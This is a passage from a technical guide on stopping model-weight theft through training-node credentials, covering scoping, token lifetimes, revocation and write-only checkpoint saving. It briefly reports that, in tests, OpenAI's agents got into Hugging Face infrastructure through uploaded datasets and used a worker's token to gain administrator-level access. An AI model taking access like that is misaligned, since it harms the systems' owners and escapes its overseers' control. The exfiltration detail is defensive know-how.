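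Microsoft made a comparable mistake, though no break-in was involved. In June 2023, researchers at the security company Wiz found a link that Microsoft's AI researchers had published on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. The link was meant to give access only to those models, but it opened the entire storage account, which held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could also overwrite and delete files, and it would have stayed valid until 2051. Wiz reported it to Microsoft, which revoked it two days later and said that no customer data had been exposed.

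The link was a bearer token with the wrong scope, and its holder could have replaced the published models with altered ones. Nobody stole it from a worker, and there is no sign that an attacker used it. Wiz pointed out that the models' file format allows code to run when a model is loaded, so people who downloaded an altered model might have run an attacker's code on their own machines. A planted checkpoint poses the same danger to every node that loads it.

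### Attacks on machine-learning systems

Attacks on Ray clusters come closest to an attack on training nodes, because many companies use Ray to run training jobs. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that, since at least September 2023, attackers had been taking over clusters exposed to the internet. Ray's job interface did not require a password, because its developers expected it to run only on a trusted network.

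Oligo found that the compromised machines exposed database passwords, private SSH keys, cloud credentials and tokens for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack. Many of the attackers used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, but even those with no interest in models could end up with credentials that gave access to them, and such credentials can be resold. Oligo reported a second wave of attacks on Ray in November 2025.

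Tools around the training cluster can leak credentials too. In August 2026, Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-64849, a critical flaw in MLflow, an open-source tool for recording training experiments and storing the resulting models. The flaw allowed outsiders to send requests through the MLflow server to internal addresses, such as a machine's metadata service, and extract sensitive information. An MLflow server may never run a training job, but it often has access to the storage that holds finished models, so it belongs in any list of machines whose credentials can reach those models.

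Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, relaying a report from the security company Sysdig, describes an attack that, like the one at Hugging Face, used the first machine mainly for its credentials. On 10 May 2026 an attacker broke into a machine running a public Marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code, and took two cloud credentials from it. The attacker used them to get a private SSH key from AWS's secrets service and had copied a database in less than an hour.

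### No public case of checkpoints stolen through a training node

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an attacker taking over a training node and using its storage credential to steal checkpoints. In the best-known leak of model weights, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in 2023 after Meta had shared them with approved researchers.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such thefts do not happen. Breach-reporting laws mostly cover personal data, and a company may prefer not to announce that its model was stolen. A theft can also be hard to notice, because the thief's requests could be mixed in with the thousands that the ranks send at every restart.

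Attackers have taken over workers, collected credentials from them and used those credentials to reach private data. The amounts of data with published sizes were small, however, so the incidents leave theft of terabytes untested. The 731 MB file is the largest download from Hugging Face for which OpenAI gives a size, and the hypothetical run's 2 TB of weights are about 2,700 times as large. Copying those weights out of a cluster would take longer and might attract more attention, but it would not require stronger permission than training nodes commonly hold.

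## How to narrow a credential to one job and one path

Administrators can narrow a checkpoint credential in stages, first to one job, then to one run's files, and finally to the files of a single node or rank. Each stage reduces what a thief can read but adds work for the administrator.

So far, the hypothetical run has had its cluster and bucket to itself. To compare the stages, suppose instead that two teams share the cluster and each team has its own bucket, which holds two runs of the same size, each with 1.2 PB of checkpoints. The hypothetical run is "run-7" in the first team's bucket.

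| Scope of the credential | What a thief with one node can read | What the administrator maintains |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | 4.8 PB, all four runs | One role |
| One job, with its team's whole bucket | 2.4 PB, two runs | One service account and one role per job |
| One run's prefix | 1.2 PB, 100 checkpoints | A path in each job's policy |
| One checkpoint's prefix | 12 TB | A new permission at every restart |
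| One node's files in one checkpoint | 5.9 GB | 2,048 permissions, which change with the layout |
| One rank's files in one checkpoint | 0.73 GB per credential, 5.9 GB per node | 16,384 permissions, which change with the layout |

The figures assume that the credential can read as well as write. In the first four rows, the thief still gets a complete set of weights. Only per-node or per-rank limits prevent that, and they are the hardest to operate. Per-rank limits add little to per-node limits, because a thief with root on a node can take the credentials of all eight ranks.

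### One identity per job

Jobs on a cluster often share one identity because they all use the machines' own role. Workload identity lets the administrator give each job its own service account instead.

On EKS, the administrator creates a role with the job's storage permissions, then an association that links the role to a service account in one namespace (a named division of a Kubernetes cluster). When a pod that uses the account starts, EKS sets environment variables that direct Amazon's software to the agent on the node. AWS allows one role per service account and up to 5,000 associations per cluster. The role should also have a condition that names the namespace and service account, so that nobody can link it to a different job by mistake.

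On GKE, the administrator grants pods access through the bucket's own policy. The policy can name one service account, a whole namespace or a whole cluster, but not a single pod. To stop clusters in the same project from sharing an identity, Google Cloud suggests using distinct names, separate projects or a condition that limits the grant to one cluster.

A job can have its own identity and still use an older, broader credential. Amazon's software looks for credentials in a fixed order and uses the first valid set it finds. According to AWS, a pod that already has credentials earlier in that order keeps using them even after an administrator associates it with a new identity. A static key left in an environment variable can therefore keep the old permissions in use without causing an error.

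Tools that launch jobs may also run them all under the same account. SkyPilot's instructions for S3 link the storage role to its default service account, so SkyPilot jobs in that namespace share one role unless the user sets up other accounts.

### Agents that run on every node

Giving each job its own identity achieves little if an agent on every node handles storage for all jobs under one identity. For example, if both teams use Google's checkpointing add-on, an attacker with root on any accelerator node can take the agent's credential and read both buckets, no matter how narrow the training pods' permissions are.

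The most direct fix is to use storage software that authenticates as the pod it serves. Google's Cloud Storage FUSE driver, which presents a bucket to programs as a folder, can use the pod's own service account. In a build of GKE 1.33.3, Google Cloud extended this to pods that share the machine's network.

If an agent must keep its own identity, the administrator can give each team a separate group of nodes and run a separate copy of the agent on each group, with its own account and bucket. HyperPod supports a similar division because AWS allows a separate role for each group of machines. The scheduler must then keep each team's jobs on that team's nodes. If the agent allows only one account per cluster, the teams need separate clusters.

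Some agents, such as GKE's built-in logging and monitoring agents, cannot use a separate identity and always use the machine's account. The administrator should let that account write logs but not access checkpoints.

### Containers that can reach the metadata service

A pod with a narrow role may still be able to get the machine's role credentials from the metadata service. AWS warns that on EKS, a container with this access may also be able to get the credentials of other pods on the same node.

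On AWS, the usual fix is to limit how far the metadata service's replies can travel. Version 2 of the service requires a program to request a session token first, and the reply containing the token has a hop limit, the maximum number of network steps it may take. A container with its own network is one step further away than the machine, so a limit of 1 stops the reply before it reaches the container. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* notes that requiring version 2 is not enough without this limit. It also recommends a Kubernetes network rule as a second barrier, and a free tool, MKAT, that checks whether pods can still reach the service.

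On GKE, workload identity blocks this route by default, because a server on the node intercepts the pods' requests. But neither cloud's protection covers pods that share the machine's network, which some training jobs do to reach fast network cards. Sharing isn't always necessary, since NVIDIA's sample training pod for one of Google's high-speed GPU networks attaches the network cards directly to the pod and leaves sharing off.

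These measures do not stop an attacker with root on the machine, so the administrator should also remove the machine role's access to checkpoints and training data.

### A policy for one run

Once run-7 has its own identity, the administrator can limit the identity to certain paths. In plain words, the policy for run-7 could be:

- These rules apply to pods that use the service account "run-7-trainer" in this cluster.
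- They may list and read objects whose names begin with "corpus-3/" in the training-data bucket.
- They may write objects whose names begin with "run-7/" in the checkpoint bucket.
- They may do nothing else.

The last line usually needs no rule of its own, because cloud providers deny any request that no policy allows. But permissions from different policies add up, so the administrator must check that no other policy gives the same account more access.

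The slash after "run-7" matters because a rule for names that begin with "run-7" would also cover "run-70/" and "run-71/". According to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, a request to list files applies to the bucket, not to any object in it, so a condition that checks only object names would let a node read the training data but not list it. To allow listing, the condition must also check the prefix in the list request.

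Under this policy, a thief could copy the training data but couldn't read any checkpoints. The nodes couldn't read checkpoints either, so a restart would need another credential, and some checkpoint libraries would fail even while saving.

Training data and checkpoints need separate rules because nodes read the data throughout the run and never change it, while they write checkpoints regularly and read them only at a restart. A single rule that allowed reading and writing in both buckets would let a thief alter the training data and read every checkpoint.

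Separate roles for training data and checkpoints are better still. If one role covers both, an administrator who suspects checkpoint theft cannot disable the role without cutting off the training data and stopping the run. The thief's checkpoint requests would also appear in the logs under the same identity as the constant reads of training data. And the program that loads the data would be able to write checkpoints, even though it is exposed to attack because it opens files that may come from outside the company. At Hugging Face, the agents got in through uploaded datasets.

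On EKS, separate roles require separate pods, because every container in a pod uses the same service account. A team could load the data in one set of pods and pass it to the training pods. If both kinds of pod ran on one node, anyone with root on that node could still use both roles.

### Issuing narrower credentials from a broad role

Writing a separate role for every run becomes tedious, and AWS limits an account to 5,000 roles. The cloud providers therefore offer ways to issue narrower credentials from one broad role.

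On AWS, a caller can attach a session policy when it requests temporary credentials for a role. The credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy allow, so the session policy can remove permissions but never add any. *AssumeRole* limits the policy's text to 2,048 characters and also limits its size after compression, so a request can fail even if the text is within the character limit. The rules for run-7 would take about 400 characters.

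EKS lets an administrator attach a session policy to a Pod Identity association, so many jobs can share one role with different limits. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* tests this with a role that can list and create buckets and a session policy that allows only listing. The pod can list the buckets but fails to create one. A change to the policy can take up to ten seconds to reach new credentials.

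EKS can also limit access with a single role by using session tags, which are labels it attaches to each pod's credentials. According to AWS, the tags include the cluster, namespace, service account and pod name. If the role's policy uses the namespace tag in place of a fixed folder name, pods in the namespace "run-7" can reach only the "run-7/" folder. Anyone who can create pods in that namespace gets the same access. EKS doesn't allow session tags and session policies together, so an administrator has to choose one.

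S3 Access Grants keeps the permissions in a list, separate from the roles. AWS's *S3 Access Grants concepts* describes how to set it up:

1. The administrator creates an Access Grants instance, which holds the list.
2. The administrator registers a location, such as a bucket, and links it to a role that can reach it.
3. The administrator adds a grant that gives one identity READ, WRITE or READWRITE access to a prefix or object in that location.
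4. The training program asks for access to a path. If a grant covers the request, the service returns temporary credentials for that grant.

By default, a program that asks S3 Access Grants for one file receives credentials for everything the grant covers. AWS's *Request access to Amazon S3 data through S3 Access Grants* explains that the program must set the privilege level to "Minimal" to get credentials for only the path it requested. According to AWS's *Accessing S3 data using credentials vended by S3 Access Grants*, a WRITE grant also allows its holder to delete objects and their older versions, so a thief could erase the copies a bucket keeps to protect against overwriting. The administrator can prevent this by linking the location to a role that cannot delete anything.

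Google Cloud limits a token with a credential access boundary, which lists buckets and the most the token may do in each. According to Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential*, this usually involves two programs. A token broker gets an ordinary token for a service account and exchanges it for one limited by the boundary, and the training program uses the limited token. One of Google's sample boundaries allows reading in one bucket and creating objects in another, which is almost the policy for run-7. Boundaries work only for Cloud Storage.

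On Azure, the equivalent is a user delegation signature, which a program adds to a web address to prove that it may use the files there. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* describes how a program with an Azure identity requests a delegation key, then uses it to sign a statement of what the holder may do, where and until when. The holder can never do more than the signer could. Azure has separate permissions for reading, listing, creating, overwriting and deleting, so a signature can allow new checkpoints without allowing changes to old ones.

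In April 2026 Microsoft made it possible to limit a signature to a prefix in all Azure storage accounts of this kind. Signatures had previously covered either a whole container (Azure's name for a bucket) or a single file (despindola, 2026, *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*). A stolen signature normally works for whoever holds it, but Microsoft has announced a preview of signatures that only one named identity can use (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*).

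The providers document these limits:

| Method | Limits |
|---|---|
| EKS Pod Identity | 5,000 associations per cluster, one role per service account |
| AWS session policy | 2,048 characters, up to 10 ready-made policies, and a limit on compressed size |
| S3 Access Grants | One instance per region in each account, 1,000 locations and 100,000 grants |
| Google credential access boundary | 10 rules per boundary, one boundary per token |
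| Azure user delegation signature | Any number of signatures from one key |

The figures for Access Grants come from AWS's *S3 Access Grants limitations*, and AWS may raise them on request.

These methods protect against a compromised node only if something outside the node sets the limit. A training program that requests access to one file through Access Grants can request access to the whole grant next time, and so can an attacker who controls the program. An attacker who finds an Azure delegation key or the token broker's original Google token on a node can create credentials as broad as the original identity allows. The program that issues the narrow credentials should therefore run on separate machines, with strong protection because it holds the broad credential for every job it serves.

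### One scope per node

If each node had its own scope, someone who stole one node's credential could read only 1/2,048 of a checkpoint. Giving each of the run's 2,048 pods its own service account would do this, but two such jobs would need 4,096 accounts. EKS could hold the associations for two jobs but not three. On GKE, Google Cloud warns that Kubernetes may shut down the servers that give pods their tokens if a cluster has more than 3,000 service accounts.

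On EKS, session tags let all 2,048 pods share one role and one service account, because the policy can limit each pod to the folder that shares its name. This works only if the checkpoint library names its folders after the pods and a replacement pod gets the same name as the one it replaces. Kubernetes can keep pod names fixed for some types of job, but not all.

With presigned URLs, the nodes don't need identities. A presigned URL is a link that, until it expires, allows one operation, such as uploading or downloading, on one S3 object. For each save, a program outside the cluster's nodes could sign an upload link for each of the 16,384 files and give each rank its own. At 48 saves a day, that is 786,432 links a day. The checkpoint software would also have to accept links instead of ordinary credentials.

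According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, anyone who has a link can use it repeatedly until it expires. A thief with one node's upload links could therefore replace that node's files even after the save finished, but could not touch any other files.

Limits on what each node can write are easier to maintain than limits on what it can read. Every node writes its own files, whatever the layout, so its write permission can depend on its position in the run. The coordinator also needs permission to write the index and the commit marker.

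### Restarting on a different number of nodes

Per-node read limits fail when a run resumes with a different layout. Suppose the hypothetical run loses 256 nodes and restarts on the remaining 1,792. If the checkpoint is simplified to one long strip of data that the nodes divide equally, each node's share grows from 5.9 GB to 6.7 GB, so the boundaries between shares move.

Node 700 now needs all of the piece that node 800 saved and a seventh of the piece that node 801 saved, but none of the piece it saved itself. If each node could read only its own old files, only the first seven nodes could load any of their new share, and none could load all of it. The restart would fail with "access denied" errors.

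Before the ranks can load anything, the run needs 3,584 new read permissions, two for each of the 1,792 nodes. Every node also needs to read the checkpoint's index. The nodes must not choose their own permissions, because a compromised node could ask for the entire checkpoint. A token broker, run by the cluster's management team, must use the index and the new layout to work out which old files each node needs. It must take the layout from the job's approved configuration, because a compromised node could report a false one.

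With presigned URLs, the broker signs a download link for each file a node needs. With Google's boundaries, it issues a new token to each node. On EKS, someone would have to update up to 1,792 associations, and AWS advises against changing associations in time-critical steps. The pods must not request credentials until the wait of up to ten seconds is over. That wait is short compared with the two to three minutes that Gaffney and colleagues measured for loading a much smaller model.

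The size limits can also prevent a session policy from listing every folder a node needs. If each node's folder has a path of about 50 characters, the policy has room for roughly 35 paths. That is enough for the restart on 1,792 nodes, but a team that loaded the checkpoint on 32 nodes for testing would need to list 64 folders for each node.

In a simpler arrangement, the broker gives every node, whatever the layout, permission to read only the checkpoint that the run is restoring. The broker then has to tell the job which checkpoint to load, because the nodes can no longer search the whole run for the latest one. An attacker who took over a node could read 12 TB instead of 1.2 PB, but that 12 TB would include a complete and recent set of weights.

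## How long a token should last, and what renewing and revoking it costs

A stolen credential does less harm if it stops working soon after the theft. Cloud providers therefore give training nodes temporary credentials, or tokens, which last from five minutes to a week. Tokens with shorter lifetimes must be renewed more often, and a node that cannot renew its token loses access to storage, which can stop the whole run.

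### From issue to expiry

A node gets a token by proving its identity to a token service. On EKS, the agent on the node exchanges each pod's Kubernetes token for temporary credentials, caches them and gives them to the programs in the pod. When the cached credentials expire, the agent repeats the exchange. S3 refuses requests signed with expired credentials.

GKE works similarly. A server on each node caches the pod's token, and Google's client libraries check how long it has left. According to Google Cloud, the server fetches a new token if less than 3 minutes and 45 seconds remain. Google advises customers who write their own storage code to make the same check.

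Renewing a token usually means repeating the original request. According to Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts*, a service account's access token comes without a refresh token, a separate credential for getting new access tokens. An attacker on the node can therefore get new tokens the same way a program on the node got its first one.

### Documented lifetimes

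| Credential | Shortest | Default | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| AWS session that a user requests with a static key | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| S3 Express session | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| EKS Pod Identity | 59 minutes, with a target role | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Google service account token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
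| GKE workload identity token | Same as the Kubernetes token | 1 hour | Same as the Kubernetes token |
| Azure delegation signature | Caller chooses | Caller chooses | 7 days |

The program that requests a token often chooses its lifetime, so an attacker who can make the same request can choose it too. According to AWS's *Update settings for a role*, anyone who assumes a role can request a session as long as the role's maximum. Administrators can't set that maximum below one hour. Requesting 15-minute sessions makes a team safer if a session leaks, but an attacker who can request sessions can still get one that lasts an hour.

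Google tokens can last longer than an hour only if an administrator has allowed it, according to Google Cloud's *Token types*. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS for a container or blob* says that an Azure signature stops working when the key that signed it expires, at most seven days after the key's start date. An administrator can set a shorter limit for a whole storage account, but that limit stops an attacker only if it is set as a rule rather than a recommendation.

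An administrator can easily shorten Pod Identity's six-hour credential lifetime by adding a target role. The agent then obtains the pod's usual role and uses it to obtain the target role. According to AWS (2025), the cached credentials last 59 minutes. This fits a general rule in AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, which caps a session at one hour when one role is used to obtain another.

S3 Express, a faster class of S3 storage, uses session credentials that last five minutes, the shortest lifetime in the table. Amazon's libraries create these sessions with the node's role credentials, and AWS re:Post's *Choosing an S3 connector for ML training with S3 Express One Zone* reports that the S3 connector for PyTorch does this without changes to the training code. The five-minute limit helps only if a thief takes the session credentials alone, because a thief with the role credentials can create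 new sessions until the role credentials expire.

Kubernetes service account tokens nominally last an hour, but according to AWS, EKS clusters accept them for up to 90 days so that older software keeps working. A token stolen from a node can therefore remain useful to an attacker long after the hour is up. These tokens give access to Kubernetes and not directly to storage, but at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a worker's token to read a secret that gave them administrator-level access.

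### What a short lifetime achieves

A short lifetime protects against someone stealing or using a token long after it was issued. If a training program prints its token in a log file and someone finds it the next day, a token that lasts one hour will already have expired. The same applies to a token in a stolen disk image, or one held by an attacker who lost access to the node some time ago. The Microsoft link that Wiz found in 2023 would have stayed valid until 2051. With a lifetime of a few hours, it would have expired long before most people could find it.

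An attacker who still controls the node doesn't lose access when a token expires, because the node keeps renewing it. Shorter tokens don't help until someone removes the attacker or takes the node's permission away.

An attacker who has lost access to the node may still have time to copy the weights before the token expires. The weights take up 4 TB of a checkpoint and can be copied in 320 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, while most tokens last an hour.

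### Estimating the exposure

The amount of data a thief can copy with one stolen token is at most

bandwidth × the shorter of (remaining lifetime, time to revocation)

or everything the token may read, if that is less. The remaining lifetime is usually shorter than the full one. A one-hour token on GKE has between 3 minutes 45 seconds and 60 minutes left when someone steals it, or about 32 minutes on average.

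These are the amounts for a token that covers the whole 1.2 PB bucket:

| Time until the token stops working | At 100 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.75 TB | 37.5 GB |
| 15 minutes | 11 TB | 113 GB |
| 1 hour | 45 TB | 450 GB |
| 6 hours | 270 TB | 2.7 TB |
| 12 hours | 540 TB | 5.4 TB |
| 7 days | The whole bucket | 76 TB |

At 100 Gbit/s, only the five-minute token expires before a thief can copy all 4 TB of weights, and it barely does. At 1 Gbit/s, a thief can copy about a ninth of the weights with a one-hour token and all of them with a twelve-hour token. Token lifetime therefore matters much more in a cluster that limits outgoing traffic.

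The bandwidth in the formula is that of the machines using the token, which may not include the node. Ten outside machines with 100 Gbit/s links could copy the 4 TB in 32 seconds, and a copy made inside the storage service uses almost none of the client's bandwidth. In either case, no lifetime in the table is short enough to protect the weights.

How quickly a token is revoked depends mostly on people. At OpenAI in July 2026, more than five and a half hours passed between the monitoring alert and the first steps to stop the tests. A one-hour token would expire before a response that slow. If a security team can revoke a token within ten minutes, the exposure at 100 Gbit/s is at most 7.5 TB, and it matters little whether the token was set to last one hour or six.

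### The load on the token service

Renewal puts little load on the token service. If each of the 2,048 nodes renews once an hour, the service receives about 0.6 requests a second. Restarts are harder to handle, because every node or rank may request a token at nearly the same moment.

| Who requests tokens, and when | Working | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every node, once an hour | 2,048 ÷ 3,600 | 0.6 |
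| Every rank, once an hour | 16,384 ÷ 3,600 | 4.6 |
| Every rank, every 15 minutes | 16,384 ÷ 900 | 18 |
| Every node, within ten seconds of a restart | 2,048 ÷ 10 | 205 |
| Every rank, within ten seconds of a restart | 16,384 ÷ 10 | 1,638 |

AWS's token service accepts 600 requests a second from each account in each region by default. The quota covers requests made with AWS credentials, such as a broker's requests for role sessions. Google's limit for exchanging tokens is 6,000 a minute, an average of 100 a second. If all 16,384 ranks asked separately, the requests would take at least 27 seconds on AWS and 2.7 minutes on Google, which is about as long as loading a 405-billion-parameter model took in the Orbax measurements.

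AWS tells customers who want a higher request limit for its token service to open a support ticket, although AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve API throttling or "Rate exceeded" errors* says increases aren't possible.

Larger clusters leave less room under the AWS request quota. According to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025), one cluster can hold 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs. If every rank renewed its token hourly, the cluster would make 222 requests a second. Renewing every 15 minutes would take 889, which is over the quota even without restarts. If each node made one request for all its ranks, renewing every 15 minutes would take only 111.

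### Caching, random delay and early renewal

Caching tokens on the node reduces token requests the most, because eight ranks can share one request. Pod Identity and GKE's workload identity both do this. An older EKS method, IAM roles for service accounts, has no node agent, so Amazon's library in each process exchanges the pod's token itself. AWS warns that unnecessary calls can cause the token service to refuse requests.

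Pod Identity also avoids the account's quota, because EKS requests the credentials on the pods' behalf. But the exchange has its own limit. AWS's *AssumeRoleForPodIdentity* lists an error for callers that send too many requests, but AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service endpoints and quotas* doesn't give the allowed rate, so administrators of a very large cluster have to find it by testing a full restart.

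The cache can become a bottleneck too. GKE's server on each node handles 500 connections at a time and makes the rest wait, so some requests may time out. Eight ranks with 64 upload threads each would open 512 connections if every thread requested its own token at once. Sharing one token among all the threads in a process avoids this.

A token broker that issues a separate narrow token to every node can also avoid most of the exchange requests. With Google's client libraries, it can create tokens with credential access boundaries locally from an intermediary token that it renews periodically. The 2,048 tokens for a restart would then need only one exchange, and Google Cloud's quota is 3,000 a minute. The intermediary token, like the broker's original one, must stay off the nodes.

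A random delay keeps nodes from all renewing at once. The nodes of a run start at nearly the same time, so their one-hour tokens also expire at nearly the same time. Without a delay, 2,048 renewals arrive in a burst every hour. If each node renews at a random point between 30 and 45 minutes after receiving its token, the requests spread over 15 minutes, at about 2.3 a second.

Renewing early also protects the run from outages of the token service. Under this schedule, every node has at least 15 minutes left on its token, so the run can continue through a 15-minute outage. Google's libraries start renewing when less than four minutes remain, and AWS's metadata service supplies new credentials at least five minutes before the old ones expire. Renewing earlier than that may require a broker, because the node's cache may keep returning the old token.

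Renewing a token early leaves time to repair the token service before the token expires, but the shorter the token's lifetime, the less time there is. If a node tries to renew a 15-minute token halfway through and the service is down, only seven and a half minutes remain to repair it, so shortening tokens makes the training run depend more on the service.

### How renewal fails

The error messages below help identify the cause. They come from Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GKE authentication issues*, AWS re:Post and the token services' documentation.

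| What the logs show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An expired-token error partway through an upload | The program kept using an old token |
| "Rate exceeded" on AWS, status 429 from Pod Identity, or QUOTA_EXCEEDED on Google | Too many requests at once |
| Status 499 from GKE's server on the node | More than 500 connections, and a program stopped waiting |
| Status 500 from GKE's server on the node | The cluster's control plane is unavailable |
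| Status 504 or "context deadline exceeded" on GKE | The node cannot reach Google's token service, perhaps because of a firewall rule |
| A read timeout when a program contacts the Pod Identity agent | The agent isn't answering |
| "Unable to fetch credentials from EKS Auth" | The agent cannot get credentials from EKS |
| "Permission denied" just after a new grant | The grant hasn't reached every part of the system |

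When a token expires during an upload, it is usually because the code read the token once and kept using it. Libraries send a large file in many requests and can use a newer token for each one, but not if the program copied the token into a variable before uploading. PyTorch's upload took 595 seconds in the Orbax measurements, so such a program would fail if its token had four minutes left at the start. Narrowing tokens makes this more likely on Google Cloud, because a token with a credential access boundary expires when the token it came from does. If a broker narrows a token with ten minutes left, the new token also lasts ten minutes.

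Training can continue after such a failure, because the upload runs in the background. The missing commit marker may be the only sign, and if the failures repeat, the run can go for hours without saving a complete checkpoint. Operators should set an alarm for late commit markers.

An outage of the token service can stop a training run even when every GPU is healthy. The program that loads training data needs a valid token to read from storage. If its token expires during the outage, it can't read any more data, and training stops once the data already in memory runs out. One node without data stops all the others, so the first token to expire limits how long the run can continue.

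Routine maintenance can prevent pods from getting new tokens. On GKE, a control plane that runs in a single zone (one of the separate sites that make up a cloud region) can become unavailable while the cluster is being upgraded or resized. Google Cloud recommends a regional cluster, which spreads the control plane over several zones.

Recovery also takes longer than the outage if programs wait between attempts. An example log in AWS's *Host credentials through network disconnections* shows a machine outside AWS waiting 84 seconds before trying again. One node still waiting delays the restart of all 2,048.

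A retry storm begins when the token service rejects some of the requests at a restart and the programs immediately retry. The usual fix is exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each rejection. Adding a random amount to each wait keeps the nodes from retrying at the same time. New pods on GKE often fail their first request anyway, because the server on the node takes a few seconds to be ready for requests. Google Cloud suggests using a small startup container that waits for the server before the training program begins.

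On AWS, other jobs in the same account can be affected too, since they share the 600 requests a second. The quota also counts calls that look up the caller's own identity, which AWS allows even when a policy explicitly denies them. An attacker on one node could send enough of these calls to delay other machines' requests. Nodes that use Pod Identity don't rely on this quota.

### Revoking a stolen token

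An administrator often cannot cancel a single token. On Google Cloud, service account tokens, workload identity tokens and tokens with a credential access boundary all stay valid until they expire. Google Cloud suggests taking permission away from the identity instead, by disabling or deleting the service account or applying a deny policy to it. Disabling or deleting the account immediately cuts off every workload that uses it. A deny policy leaves the account in place for investigators, but it also blocks the tokens of all 2,048 nodes. On Azure, an administrator can revoke a storage account's delegation keys, which cancels every signature made with them.

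The usual remedy on AWS is a rule that denies every request made with credentials issued before a certain time. Nodes can then get newer credentials and keep working, but so can an attacker who still controls a node. The administrator must therefore remove the compromised node from the cluster before choosing the time.

Under a shared role, this rule stops the whole run and any other job that uses the role. Every node is using credentials from before the cutoff, and the Pod Identity agent may keep handing them out from its cache for up to six hours. AWS says recreating the pods makes a changed association take effect sooner. Recreating them should also replace the denied credentials, but the job then has to restart from its last checkpoint.

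If a thief could have read a complete set of weights, the administrator should revoke the token at once, even though this loses the work done since the last checkpoint. The next checkpoint may be up to half an hour away, and in that time a thief with a 100 Gbit/s link could copy 22.5 TB, more than five times the size of the weights as stored.

Even then, the block may not take effect immediately. New role grants on Google Cloud usually take about two minutes to spread through its systems, and sometimes seven or more. If denials spread at the same speed, a thief could copy another 1.5 to 5 TB after the administrator acts. On S3 Express, each session carries its own permissions, according to AWS's *CreateSession*, so a thief may be able to keep using an existing session until its five-minute lifetime ends.

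### Confining the interruption to one node

If each node has its own role, the administrator can block one node while the other 2,047 keep valid credentials and other jobs continue. The run still stops, but only as it would after a hardware failure. The hypothetical run would need 2,048 roles, which exceeds AWS's default limit of 1,000 per account. AWS will raise the limit to as many as 10,000 on request, though some of its documentation gives 5,000 as the maximum.

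Session tags do nearly the same thing with one role. The tags include a unique ID for each pod, so an administrator can add a rule to the role that denies requests tagged with the ID of the pod on the compromised node. The replacement pod has a different ID and works normally, even if it takes over the old pod's name. A team that narrows its credentials with session policies instead of tags can't revoke them this way.

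An attacker with root may also have taken the credentials of every other pod on the node. The administrator has to deny those too and keep the scheduler from placing new pods there. If a token turns up outside the cluster and nobody can tell which node it came from, the administrator has to deny every earlier session and restart the run.

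## How to let workers write checkpoints they cannot read back

Taking away the nodes' permission to read checkpoints protects the stored weights even if nobody notices that a token was stolen, whereas revoking the token helps only after someone notices. The nodes save under a writer identity that can add checkpoints to the bucket but cannot read them back. An attacker who takes over a node gets the data in its memory but nothing from the bucket. After a failure, the run loads its checkpoint through a separate reader identity.

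The common checkpoint libraries read, list and delete while they save, even though a save only sends data out and should need only write permission. A team that simply removes the other permissions will probably break saving.

### The storage operations in a save

PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem* and AWS's *Source code for s3torchconnector.dcp.s3_file_system*, the connector that links PyTorch to S3, show the steps of one save:

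1. Every rank checks whether the checkpoint's folder already contains an index, a file called ".metadata". The connector sends S3 a HEAD request, which returns an object's size and other details without its contents.
2. Every rank uploads its shard.
3. The coordinator uploads the new index under a temporary name, ".metadata.tmp".
4. The coordinator checks again for an old index and deletes any it finds.
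5. The coordinator renames the temporary index to ".metadata". Ordinary S3 buckets have no rename operation, so the connector copies the object to the new name and deletes the original.

Only the two uploads can work with write permission alone, because S3 treats a HEAD request as a read and a copy needs read permission on the original.

Orbax needs more permissions because its leader does more than read the other nodes' metadata. Orbax's source code shows that the leader also deletes whatever an interrupted save left at the same path before it starts a new one. The leader can also update a small file with the completion time. Orbax's *API Overview* describes an option that deletes all incomplete checkpoints when a job starts.

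| Operation | Software | Permission on S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Check for an existing checkpoint | PyTorch, Orbax | Read or list |
| Clear away an interrupted save | Orbax | List, delete |
| Upload shards | PyTorch, Orbax | Write |
| Build the index from other nodes' metadata | Orbax | Read, write |
| Delete an old index | PyTorch | Delete |
| Rename the new index | PyTorch | Read, write, delete |
| Write the commit marker | Orbax | Write |
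| Delete old checkpoints | Orbax, Ray | List, delete |

Google Cloud asks customers who use its PyTorch connector to grant permission to create, list and read objects. The connector also needs delete permission if it joins small training files into larger ones to speed up downloads. Google Cloud suggests the Storage Object User role, which includes all of these permissions.

### Replacing the operations that need read permission

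If workers have only write permission, the PyTorch save fails at step 1, the existence check, before any rank has uploaded anything. S3 returns "access denied" to a caller that can neither read nor list, whether or not the object exists. The connector continues only if S3 returns "not found", so it raises an error.

AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes a header, If-None-Match, that makes S3 reject an upload if an object with that name already exists. The writer needs no read permission for this. Using the header is also safer than checking first, because another program could create the object between the check and the upload.

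On an ordinary disk, writing the index under a temporary name and then renaming it protects readers from a half-written file. S3 doesn't need the rename because, according to AWS's *Uploading and copying objects using multipart upload in Amazon S3*, it creates an object only after it has received all the parts and a final request to join them. The coordinator can therefore upload the index under its final name. It uploads the index last, so the index still works as a commit marker.

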